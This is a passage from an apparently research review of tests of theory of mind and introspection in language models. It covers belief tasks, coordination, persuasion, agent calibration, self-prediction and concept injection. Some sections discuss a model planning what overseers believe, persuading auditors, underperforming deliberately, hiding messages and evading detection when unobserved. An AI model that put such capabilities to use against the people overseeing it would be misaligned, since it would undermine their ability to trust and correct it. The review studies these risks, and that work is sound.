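A model that writes out its reasoning has more opportunity to take into account that a bag is transparent. De Haan and colleagues tested four such models: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. They tested Claude both with and without reasoning, because its reasoning could be switched off. On the ordinary Sally-Anne stories, every model got full marks on questions about one character's belief, and only Grok-3-mini made mistakes on questions about a belief about a belief.

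For a harder test, the researchers wrote new stories on the same principles as Ullman's, because newer models might have trained on his. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoebox, closes it, writes "nike shoes" on it and then reads his own label. With its reasoning off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When they asked why, Claude corrected itself, pointing out that Jake had packed the box. They gave half marks for such corrections. On the 14 altered items, Claude scored 7 points without reasoning and 10 with it, and the other three models scored between 9 and 9.5.

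Most of the points the reasoning models lost were on four items that depend on what is in plain view. In one of these, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while he is out. The flower is on top of the suitcase, so Adu should see it when he comes back. Claude treated this as a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. No model scored any points on the two items like this one. On the other two, which involve transparent containers, only GPT-5 scored, and it got half marks. De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories are easy only for someone who can picture the scene. The intended answer is also open to dispute, because Adu expects the flower to be on the chest and may well look there first.

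They conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, but does not give them a new kind of social understanding. Claude's correction about the shoebox fits this, although the question "why?" may have acted as a hint. The researchers acknowledge that Claude with its reasoning off differs from its base model, so the comparison can't show how much the extra training contributed.

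De Haan and colleagues also reproduce scores that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025 for several older models on reworded Sally-Anne stories. In some of the stories the character misses the move, and in others she sees it. If *F* is the share of correct answers on false-belief stories and *T* the share on true-belief stories, the quantity

*D* = *F* + *T* − 1

shows how far a model's answer depends on what the character saw, provided that its wrong answers always name the other place. A model that always names the old place has *F* = 1 and *T* = 0, so *D* is zero. It is also zero for a model that always names the new place or tosses a coin, and it reaches 1 only if every answer is right.

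| Model | False-belief stories correct (*F*) | True-belief stories correct (*T*) | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (no separate reasoning) | 38.5% | 80.5% | 0.19 |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% | 0.36 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 0.28 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 0.28 |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37% | 0.36 |
| o1, high effort | 97% | 49% | 0.46 |

When o3-mini reasoned for longer, it did far better on false-belief stories but lost exactly as much on true-belief stories, so it had only become more likely to assume that people are mistaken. Longer reasoning helped o1, whose *D* rose by about a tenth. The reasoning models had a higher *D* than GPT-4o, but the gap was much smaller than on false-belief stories alone. o1-preview and o1 were also more consistent than GPT-4o. In FANToM, a test built on conversations that some characters partly miss, a model gets credit only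 if it answers every question in a set correctly. On its strictest measure, o1-preview scored 44%, o1 between 28% and 38%, and GPT-4o 11%, while o3-mini never scored above 2%.

### How the ability grows during training

If theory of mind appeared suddenly in training, that would be some evidence for the threshold claim. Rivière and colleagues looked for this in two families of open models, Olmo2 and Pythia, whose developers have published copies saved at many points during training. They used 192 short passages. In one, David puts some wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge. The passage then breaks off, either at "David thinks the wine is in the" or at "David goes to get the wine from the", and the researchers compare the probabilities of the two places as the next word:

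log₂( *p*(garage) / *p*(fridge) )

A positive value counts as correct if David missed the move, and a negative one if he saw it.

Models needed both size and long training to do better than chance. The Pythia models, which had trained on at most about a tenth as much text as the Olmo2 models, stayed at chance whatever their size. The smallest Olmo2 model also stayed at chance despite its long training, while the two larger ones, with 7 and 13 billion weights, improved late in training. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports that in another study, Sean Trott and colleagues compared 41 finished models from five families and found that sensitivity to what characters know rises with model size.

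The largest Olmo2 model's scores changed suddenly near the end of the first stage of training. It began to get false-belief passages containing the word "thinks" right, but at the same point it began to get true-belief passages containing that word wrong. Both changes would follow if the model had come to favour the object's original location whenever a passage contained "thinks", as o3-mini favoured that location when it reasoned for longer. The sudden change in scores is therefore only weak evidence of a sudden gain in understanding.

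Scoring answers as right or wrong can also make a gradual improvement look sudden. A model gets the passage wrong if it gives the garage a probability of 49% and the fridge 51%, but right if those figures are reversed. If many passages are close to 50%, a small, steady shift in the probabilities will change many answers at about the same time. To tell a real jump from this artefact, researchers need to look at the probabilities as well as the number of correct answers.

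When the passage ended with David going to fetch the wine, both larger Olmo2 models did worse than chance if he had a false belief. They could complete a sentence about his belief but not predict where he would go, the same gap SimpleToM had found. Post-training clearly narrowed this gap in the 13-billion-parameter model, so testing only the base model would have missed part of the ability.

Rivière and colleagues then asked about simpler facts. The 13-billion-parameter model learned where the object was at the start and end of the story before it learned to answer the belief questions. But it could not identify who had put the object in its original location. When the passage ended with "Marta thinks", it tended to favour the garage, even though Marta had moved the wine to the fridge. A person who understood why David is mistaken could easily answer both questions. The model seems to have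 learned several partly separate heuristics that together give the right answer about David.

### Planning what someone will believe

The tests so far ask a model what a character believes in a situation somebody else has set up. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the task by asking the model to arrange events so that a character would form a given belief. For example, the goal might be for Ava to believe the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is really in the lobby. The model can send Ava into the kitchen while the machine is there, send her out, and then move the machine to the lobby. The characters do whatever the model directs and otherwise only watch. Some tasks combined two or three such goals, and some required one character to have a false belief about another's belief.

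Every task also had an ordinary version, in which the model read a story where the goals had already been achieved and answered questions about it. This allows an unusually clean comparison between answering and acting. The table gives the results for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

| Model | Answered every question correctly | Brought about every goal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 0.2% |
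| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

Three models answered more than 80% of the question sets correctly but achieved the goals less than half the time. Acting is harder partly because all the goals have to hold at once, and a step that achieves one may undo another. GPT-5 was about equally good at both, but it often succeeded at one version of a task while failing the other, so its answers to the questions were a poor guide to which of its plans would work.

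Forty people did the same tasks using a click-and-drag display, and GPT-5 was the only model to beat them. They were online panel members with no special expertise who had passed two easy practice tasks. GPT-5's success rate varied by about five percentage points between story settings, such as a hotel and a military base, while the people's varied by one. If GPT-5 were relying only on who had seen what, the setting should have made no difference.

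Slater and colleagues found that people and models were better at producing true beliefs than false ones, and they count this as a good sign for alignment. It is only a modest sign, because hiding something takes more planning than showing it, and the gap was much smaller for GPT-5 than for some other models. The experiment also did not test whether a model would choose to deceive anyone, because the researchers set all the goals.

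GPT-5's result supports part of the third premise of the threshold argument, that a system can foresee how its overseers will react and act accordingly, because GPT-5 could choose actions for their effect on what someone would believe. But the characters in this task had no suspicions or motives. Each simply believed what they had last seen, and the task's software tracked all their beliefs automatically. An overseer who wonders why she has been sent out of the room would be much harder to plan for.

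### Coordinating without talking

Coordination is a different test of functional theory of mind, because success depends on what both players know. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model different professions and the same four words, and asked them to pick the same word without communicating. The solution is a Schelling point, an option that each player chooses because they expect the other to choose it too. In one game, the players were a tailor and a surgeon, and the words were "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches".

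The best choice depends on what the partners know about each other. If both know each other's profession, they should pick "stitches", which suits both. If only the tailor knows her partner's profession, the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, so the tailor should pick "scalpel" instead of a tailoring word. The surgeon should also pick "scalpel", because she knows that her partner knows her profession. If neither knows anything about the other, Rocca and colleagues expect both to choose "bicycle", the only word unrelated to either job.

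Fourteen models were tested in 90 games each. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice in nearly every game of the first two kinds. Most of the others, which were smaller, did so in only 20 to 30% of the games in which one player lacked information. That is still better than chance, since two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word one time in sixteen. Typically, the player with more information failed to allow for the other's ignorance. When neither player knew anything, most models failed almost completely unless they were instructed to think about what the other player knew, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that instruction. Some models described both players' knowledge correctly and still failed to coordinate.

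The scoring is strictest where neither player knows the other's profession. A surgeon who sees "fabric" on the list might guess that her partner is a tailor and choose "stitches". If the tailor reasoned the same way, the two would win the game, but the researchers would not count their answer as the expected solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios and judged the models' reasoning, which could have favoured it. There is no human score for comparison.

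Each model played with a copy of itself, so it could have succeeded by predicting what it would do in the other's place. This strategy, the simplest form of simulation theory, works unusually well between copies, as in the prisoner's dilemma that Meulemans and colleagues describe. Pairing Gemini with a different model or a person would show how much of its success depended on playing with a copy. Rocca and colleagues plan to test both pairings.

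### Playing against an opponent that adapts

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, compared models with people in two competitive games. In one, an employee decides in each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. People and models played the employee for 150 rounds against a computer program that learned what they expected and tried to exploit it. GPT-5 earned about as much as people. GPT-4.1 earned much less, mainly because it almost always shirked. When the researchers told it to predict the employer's move before choosing its own, its average payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8 points, close to what people earned.

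This benefit may not come from thinking about the other player. The same instruction raised the payoff of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 14.2 to 22.4, even though that model predicted the employer's move significantly worse than chance. Players who changed their move more often tended to earn more, so becoming less predictable may help against an opponent that learns habits, even without a good model of that opponent.

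Sohail and colleagues fitted several mathematical accounts of how a player might choose her moves. In the simplest, she repeats whatever has worked. In a more complex one, she tracks the employer's habits. In the most complex, she also allows for how her own moves will affect what the employer does next. This last account fitted both the people and GPT-5 best. But when the researchers used it to simulate GPT-5's play, the simulated player changed its move in 43% of rounds, while GPT-5 itself had done so in 53%. So GPT-5 may have been doing something that none of the accounts describes.

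The other game was rock-paper-scissors, with letters replacing the usual names because language models have biases about those words. The opponents used level-*k* reasoning at level 0, 1 or 2, and a player who recognises the level can win by reasoning one step further. People did slightly worse as their opponents became more sophisticated, and the DeepSeek model did much worse. GPT-5 did better, and in the fitted account it reasoned one level above each opponent.

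GPT-5 had some advantages that had little to do with understanding minds. It received the history of earlier moves as text, while the people had to rely on memory and choose within three seconds. All the opponents were algorithms, so a player could win by finding the pattern in their moves. Within each group, the players who more often reasoned at the right level did not score significantly higher.

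### Persuasion

The strongest evidence that language models can influence real people comes from an experiment by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other universities, first released in June 2026. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement about British policy. Each person then chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader and rated the statement again. The systems included versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

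The human persuaders were ordinary members of an online panel, winners of a persuasion tournament among more than a thousand people, or elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win cash prizes. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. No individual persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI average. In a separate experiment with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children.

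Hackenburg and colleagues found evidence that the AI's advantage came from the length and speed of its replies, which is a simpler explanation than a better understanding of its listeners. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half over each, whereas the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had since had eight hours of coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero.

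The researchers had also instructed the AI to persuade by providing information. A long reply full of relevant facts may work on most listeners, so the AI could do well without knowing much about any of them. Its advantage held for all ten topics and nearly all the groups of listeners the researchers examined, as one would expect if it relied mostly on a general method. The amount of information may not fully explain the advantage, though. After coaching, the debaters made about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness hardly changed.

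These results don't rule out that the AI modelled its listeners. Even at human length and speed, it did as well as coached champions, who presumably pay attention to the person they are talking to. Researchers could test whether the AI did too by having it write arguments for one listener and sending them to another with the same opening opinion. If the arguments worked equally well on the second listener, the AI would have gained nothing from modelling the first. Researchers could also give the AI false information about what a listener believes and measure how much less persuasive it becomes.

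For safety, whether a system can persuade people matters more than how it does so. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a system with bad aims could use persuasion on its auditors. It could win them over with the number of its arguments, without understanding what the auditors think, so tests of theory of mind would not detect the risk.

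## Tests of what language models know about themselves

A language model may correctly state that it is a language model, which company made it and that such models make mistakes in arithmetic. But it could have learned all of this from text about AI. To test whether a model can also introspect, researchers have to ask about something its training text doesn't contain, and check that an outsider couldn't have worked out the answer from the same evidence.

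Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) define introspection in *Looking Inward*. A model knows a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model that has the first model's training data does not report it when asked the same question. By this definition, "I am GPT-4o" is not introspective even when true, because OpenAI probably put it in the training data or the prompt.

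### Knowing what one knows

Perhaps the most useful thing a model could know about itself is when it is likely to be wrong. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when she forecast a 70% chance of rain. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic applied this standard to language models in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were in the right format. For open-ended questions, they had the model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that the answer was true.

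They also trained models to estimate, before proposing an answer, the probability that they knew it. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of question, although the estimates were less well calibrated on them. The estimates rose when the prompt contained a relevant source or a hint for a mathematical problem, so they depended on the help available as well as the topic.

But much of what makes a question hard is public knowledge. Anyone can guess that a model is more likely to know the capital of France than the name of a medieval bishop. To show privileged access, a model would have to predict its own mistakes better than an outsider could. Binder and colleagues report that Kadavath's group made this comparison with models at the level of GPT-3, with mixed but generally positive results.

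In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) explain why such an advantage is hard to detect. They recorded the activations of three mid-sized models as each read a question, and trained simple classifiers to predict from these whether a given model would answer correctly. One model's activations usually predicted another model's success about as well as they predicted its own. However, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. On questions where two models differed, a model's own activations were the better predictor by about 5% for factual questions, but gave no advantage for mathematical ones. This makes sense if models memorise different facts but a given sum is about equally difficult for all of them. The classifiers show that the information is present in the network, but the model may not be able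 to report it.

### Agents that predict their own success

Calibration matters more when a model works as an agent, using tools such as a code editor to carry out a long, multi-step task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models the same 100 programming tasks, and the models failed most of them. A second copy of each model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during it and after it ended. This copy could read the files but couldn't run code.

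| Model | Actual success | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three quarters | After the work ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Before the work began, Gemini's average estimate was 99%.

A model can be well calibrated and still be unable to predict which tasks it will fail. If it succeeds at a quarter of its tasks and estimates a 25% chance of success for each one, its calibration is perfect but its estimates are useless for deciding which tasks to give to a person. Researchers also measure AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. Before the work began, the three models scored between 0.53 and 0.64. After it ended, they scored between 0.51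 and 0.58, even though the copy could see the finished code. With only 100 tasks this drop could be chance, but it occurred in all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code makes the model more confident. In one case the copy raised its estimate from 45% to 82% after seeing the code, which then failed.

Claude's confidence fell during the work, but it fell more on the tasks it went on to solve (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points), so the drop is not good evidence of a growing awareness of trouble. Instructing the copy to look for bugs, instead of asking it whether the code was correct, reduced overconfidence. However, GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad code, so the instruction did not help it tell them apart. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for bad code, though again the difference could be chance.

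The copy made these estimates by reading the code as any other reviewer would. It had no access to the activations that had produced the code, so the estimates did not require introspection. The test measures how well a model knows what models like itself can do.

Overconfidence is common in other tests too. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models from three families to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks, and all of them expected to do better than they did. The more capable Claude models seemed less overconfident than the weaker ones, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models predicted whether they could complete tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. On one set of tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder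 set, the models lowered their predictions, but their success rates fell by more.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tests whether an agent knows which tasks it tends to fail and whether it knows when a particular attempt will fail. Two small Qwen models carried out simulated household tasks several times each and stated their confidence as they went. In the first three steps, their confidence distinguished tasks they usually completed from tasks they usually failed, with an AUROC of about 0.83. It was much worse at distinguishing successful from unsuccessful attempts at the same task, scoring about 0.65 over all steps. A rule based only on the number of steps taken did better, scoring 0.75 for one model and 0.68 for the other.

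None of these tests shows whether models are equally overconfident about their ability to tell when they are unobserved. That overconfidence would make a misbehaving system easier to catch.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Binder and colleagues asked models to predict their own behaviour, then compared the predictions with what the models actually did. For example, the researchers might ask a model what the second character of its completion would be if it were given the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". The model must answer without writing out any reasoning. In a separate conversation, the researchers give it the phrase itself. If it completes the phrase with "Fuji", the correct prediction was "u". Asking about a property of the completion prevents the model from ignoring the question and simply completing the phrase. The researchers also asked models to predict whether a number they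 produced would be even or odd, or whether they would choose the option that made more money.

Without special training the models did badly, usually no better than someone who always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore fine-tuned them, which means that they trained them further on a chosen set of examples. The main experiment had three steps:

1. They fine-tuned model A on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, with the correct answers.
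2. They fine-tuned model B on the same number and mix of questions, also about A's behaviour and also with the correct answers.
3. They asked both models to predict A's behaviour on kinds of task that had not appeared in the training.

Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%.

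This suggests privileged access because B had seen as many examples of A's behaviour as A had. If both models relied only on those examples, the more capable one should have done at least as well. GPT-4o was generally more capable than Llama but predicted Llama's behaviour less accurately than Llama did. Llama was not simply better at this kind of question, because GPT-4o did better than Llama when the task was to predict GPT-4o. More examples did not help GPT-4o, whose accuracy in predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000.

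Two further results are hard to explain by memorised examples. The training used only each model's most likely answer, but the models also learned how likely their other answers were. For instance, if a model named a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%, the second letter of its answer would be "a" 70% of the time. Fine-tuning Llama on its own behaviour reduced its average error in predicting such probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7. Fine-tuning another model on Llama's behaviour reduced the error only to 21.3.

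Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour after it had learned to predict itself. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 responses from Claude, without including any questions about how it would behave. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so the model had not just memorised a description of its earlier behaviour.

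Binder and colleagues think these results may come from self-simulation, in which the model, while reading the question, computes what it would write by its usual process and then extracts the second letter. B cannot do this for A because B's process would produce B's own answer. Simulation theory explains our knowledge of other people in roughly the same way, except that here the simulator and its subject are the same. Self-simulation would also explain why the predictions followed the change in behaviour.

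Self-simulation is a very limited kind of self-knowledge because it lets a model predict what it would do but not explain why. It also gives A no advantage over an observer who can run A, since the observer could give it the phrase and look at the completion. Whether A has privileged access therefore depends on whether the observer may use A itself or only a record of its behaviour.

The failures fit this explanation. The models could not predict the length of their own responses, the name of the main character in a story they would write, or whether a film review they wrote would be favourable. A model can work out one word while it reads a question, but probably not a whole review. The models also had no special insight into whether they would change an answer after a question such as "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, but GPT-4o was slightly better at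 predicting it about Llama.

Training the models to predict their own behaviour did not clearly improve their ability to coordinate with copies of themselves, underperform deliberately, or hide messages in text. If self-modelling produced a sudden gain in dangerous abilities, one might have expected some improvement. However, the models were weak by current standards, and they were trained to make very simple predictions.

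### Grammar and sampling temperature

One weakness of comparing A with B is that they differ in training data and design, so A may do better because the way it predicts resembles the way it answers. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) therefore compared models that were much more alike in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

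They used pairs of sentences such as "The cats are asleep" and "The cats is asleep". A language model assigns a probability *P* to every sentence, so researchers can measure its preference for one over the other without asking it anything:

preference = log *P*(first sentence) − log *P*(second sentence)

Researchers can also ask the model which of two sentences is better English, and measure how strongly it favours one reply. If the model has access to its own probabilities, its replies should match them more closely than they match those of a very similar model.

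Across 21 open models, Song and colleagues found no such advantage. A model's replies matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched its own probabilities no better than similarity alone would predict. The result was the same when the models had to choose the next word of a text, even in nonsense passages where no choice was correct. The models answered the questions about grammar well, so they had mostly understood them.

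Comparing a model with a near twin is a demanding test, because a model that described its own probabilities perfectly would describe its twin's almost perfectly too. But the replies about grammar described neither model's probabilities well, and the correlation between a model's replies and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. Song and colleagues conclude that models use different knowledge to answer questions about language than to produce it. They did not fine-tune the models to report on themselves, and the models in Binder's experiment also did badly before fine-tuning. Together, the two results suggest that models have little ability to report on themselves unless someone trains them to.

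Another dispute concerns sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a program picks each token from the model's probabilities. At zero it always picks the most probable token, and at higher settings it picks unlikely ones more often. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan had Google's Gemini write a sentence and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. In one example it judged correctly, and they counted this as a "lightweight" form of introspection because the temperature had affected the sentence, which had then affected the report.

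Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) reply in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a correct self-report isn't necessarily introspection. If someone takes your temperature while you sleep and shows you the thermometer when you wake, you can correctly say that you have a fever, but you haven't introspected. They propose that introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

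They then repeated the experiment with four GPT and Gemini models, varying the kind of sentence as well as the temperature. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (fictional creatures), and a low one when asked for a factual sentence. The real setting made little difference. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's from its sentence, and in both cases they did no better than chance.

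The temperature was especially hard for the model to know by looking inward, because the program applies it after the network has computed its probabilities. The model can infer it only from the words chosen. The model's failure shows that a correct report can come from public clues, but it is little evidence about whether models have access to states inside the network.

### Dispositions acquired in training

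A model may be able to describe a habit it acquired in post-training even if nobody has described that habit to it. Jan Betley and colleagues tested this in 2025 by fine-tuning models on examples of a behaviour without naming it. They fine-tuned one model on insecure computer code, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that it could then produce the sentence "The code I write is insecure". They trained other models to make either risky or cautious choices, and these models described their attitude to risk with significant accuracy. The conversation contained no examples of the choices, so the models couldn't have inferred the habit from what they had just done.

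The training text also contained no statement that these particular models took risks. But a model could learn both the habit and the description without looking inward. People who take risks often describe themselves as risk-takers, so a model that learns to imitate their choices may also learn to imitate their self-descriptions. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this possibility in *Self-Interpretability*, and Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest a similar one for the insecure code. The self-description would be true, but it would result from the same training as the habit, not from the habit itself. Researchers could test this by changing the habit without giving the model any new text that people associate with risk-taking, and checking whether the description changed too.

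### The weights behind a choice

Plunkett and colleagues made the imitation of familiar self-descriptions much less likely by giving models preferences that no real person was likely to have. They invented 100 decision-makers, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five respects, including floor area and ceiling height. For each respect the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100, so Macbeth was as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them. If *oᵢ* is an option's value in respect *i* and *ωᵢ* is the weight, Macbeth chose the option with the higher total

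Σ *ωᵢ* *oᵢ*

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without showing the models the weights behind those choices. They then used the models' new choices to work out which weights the models had learned to use. In separate conversations, they asked the models how much weight they gave each factor.

The reported weights correlated with the actual ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before fine-tuning, the same models scored 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge of what people like could not explain the result. When the researchers then trained the models on the correct weights of half the decision-makers and tested them on the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The best result that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people describing their own choices is about 0.80.

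The training also helped the models describe preferences they already had. A model asked to choose a cereal for Jean Valjean has to rely on its own idea of what he would like. Across 100 new characters, the correlation between GPT-4o's reported and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71. But these weights were not random, so another model with similar ideas about Jean Valjean might have predicted them. Binder's comparison between models would test this.

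Plunkett and colleagues say they do not know whether the models introspected. Learning to choose as Macbeth might also have taught the models to describe his preferences correctly without examining how they chose. Still, the reports were far more detailed than "I take risks", and training made them more accurate in cases it had not covered. Li and colleagues, cited in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), found that models need much less training data to explain themselves than to explain other models.

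### Explanations that leave out the cause

A model that can report what drove a choice may still fail to do so in its ordinary explanations. Researchers can check this by asking the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the hint makes the model switch to C, but its written reasoning argues for C on other grounds, the explanation has left out the cause. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), cited by Plunkett and colleagues, found that models' written reasoning does not always reflect the factors that guided their answers. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers similarly explained their choice of stockings without mentioning the stockings' position, which had influenced it.

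This evidence is compatible with Plunkett's results, because the questions differ. Plunkett and colleagues told the models which five factors to rate. Tests of written reasoning usually check whether a model mentions an influence unprompted, and a model might leave out a factor that it could have reported if asked.

Many researchers consider it unsafe to correct unfaithful reasoning by rewarding models for reasoning that looks honest. Plunkett and colleagues note that training a model directly on its written reasoning could encourage it to deceive. They suggest training models to describe their decisions in separate exercises where researchers know the right answer. They hope this will also make the models' ordinary reasoning more faithful, but they have not yet tested it.

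### Recognising one's own text

A language model might be able to recognise its own writing by computing how probable each word is, since text it wrote should generally contain words to which it assigns high probability. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports that a classifier using a model's activations can distinguish the model's own short news summaries from human ones. The question is whether the model can use such information when asked who wrote a text.

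Early results conflicted on whether models can recognise their own text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found some ability in several models, and that training could make them very good at it. But Tim Davidson and colleagues found that models chose the answer they considered best, whoever had written it. Post-training may make a difference. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reports that Christopher Ackerman and colleagues found that an assistant version of Llama with 8 billion weights succeeded at the task, while its base model did poorly.

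In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model wrote 100 short texts and 100 longer ones, then judged the texts of all ten. When asked whether they had written a text, the models were right an average of 82% of the time for the short texts and 72% for the long ones. A model that always answered no would have been right 90% of the time. When the models had to pick the author from a list of ten, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

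The models attributed too many texts to GPT and Claude models, which had written 40% of the longer texts but received 97.7% of the guesses. In their written reasoning, models often associated good writing with these well-known families and expected less of Chinese models, even when the model reasoning was itself Chinese. They relied on what people say about AI models instead of information about their own writing. GPT-5 usually denied authorship, and in one case reasoned that it shouldn't claim a text without being certain. Such denials may reflect caution learned in post-training as much as an inability to recognise its own text.

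### Knowing one's own circumstances

The broadest of these tests is the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which Laine and colleagues introduced in *Me, Myself, and AI*. It contains over 13,000 questions in seven categories. The questions test whether a model knows that it is a language model and whether it can recognise its own text, predict its own behaviour, follow instructions that depend on knowing what it is, and tell an evaluation from real use.

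*SAD* describes a shorter version of its test, SAD-mini, with only 5 of the 16 tasks. TakeoverBench's *Situational Awareness* page, which tracks scores on such tests, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 85% on SAD-mini. This high score combines different kinds of knowledge. A model can learn from text or from its developer that it is an AI without a body, but it can't learn from text which word it will write next in an unfamiliar sentence. Binder's experiment suggests that these abilities are separate, because training models to predict their own behaviour improved their scores on the SAD task about predicting their own tokens, but not consistently on the others.

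The source of a model's knowledge about its circumstances may not matter much for the threshold argument, as long as the model recognises that what it has read about AI systems applies to itself. Models can fail to make this connection. In Bai's test, GPT-5 considered whether GPT-5 might have written a text and rejected the idea, giving as its reason that GPT-5 had not been released yet.

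## Experiments that change a model's internal state and ask it to report

When a language model says it is thinking about the sea, it may be representing the sea in its activations, or it may just have produced a plausible sentence. Conversation alone can't show which is true, because the model has read countless descriptions of people's thoughts and could give the same answers in either case. Researchers can check the claim by looking inside the model. A better test is to change the internal state and see whether the report changes too.

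In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used a technique he calls concept injection. He added the activation pattern of a known concept to a running Claude model and asked whether it noticed anything. The prompt is the same with and without the injection, so the model can't get the answer from the text.

### How concept injection works

1. The researcher derives a vector for a concept such as bread. He gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", records its activations at one layer just before it answers, and subtracts the average activations for the same prompt with 100 other words. The remaining list of numbers roughly represents what is special about bread.
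2. He tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so in half of the trials.
3. He asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. While the model processes this question and writes its answer, he adds the vector to its activations at the chosen layer.
5. He repeats the trial without the injection and compares the answers.

If **h** is the model's activations at that layer, **v** the concept vector and α the strength of the injection, the model continues its computation with

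**h**′ = **h** + α**v**

Lindsey tested 50 words at several injection strengths and layers, and another Claude model judged the answers. A successful answer had to be coherent, claim to detect a thought, and name the right concept or a closely related one. The claim of detection could not come after the concept was named. This order matters because an injection makes the model more likely to talk about the concept, and a model that had just written about bread for no reason could infer from its own text that someone had interfered.

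Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the network. Lindsey found these settings by trying many, so 20% is a best case. In 100 trials without an injection, the model never claimed to detect one. Claude Opus 4 did about as well, and the other Claude models did worse. All of these models predate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

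The model usually missed weak injections, while strong ones dominated its answers. For instance, an injection of "vegetables" led it to write that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Sometimes the model denied detecting an injection that still affected its answer: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" were the easiest to detect. Random vectors were much harder, and even at a high strength the model reported only 9 in 100.

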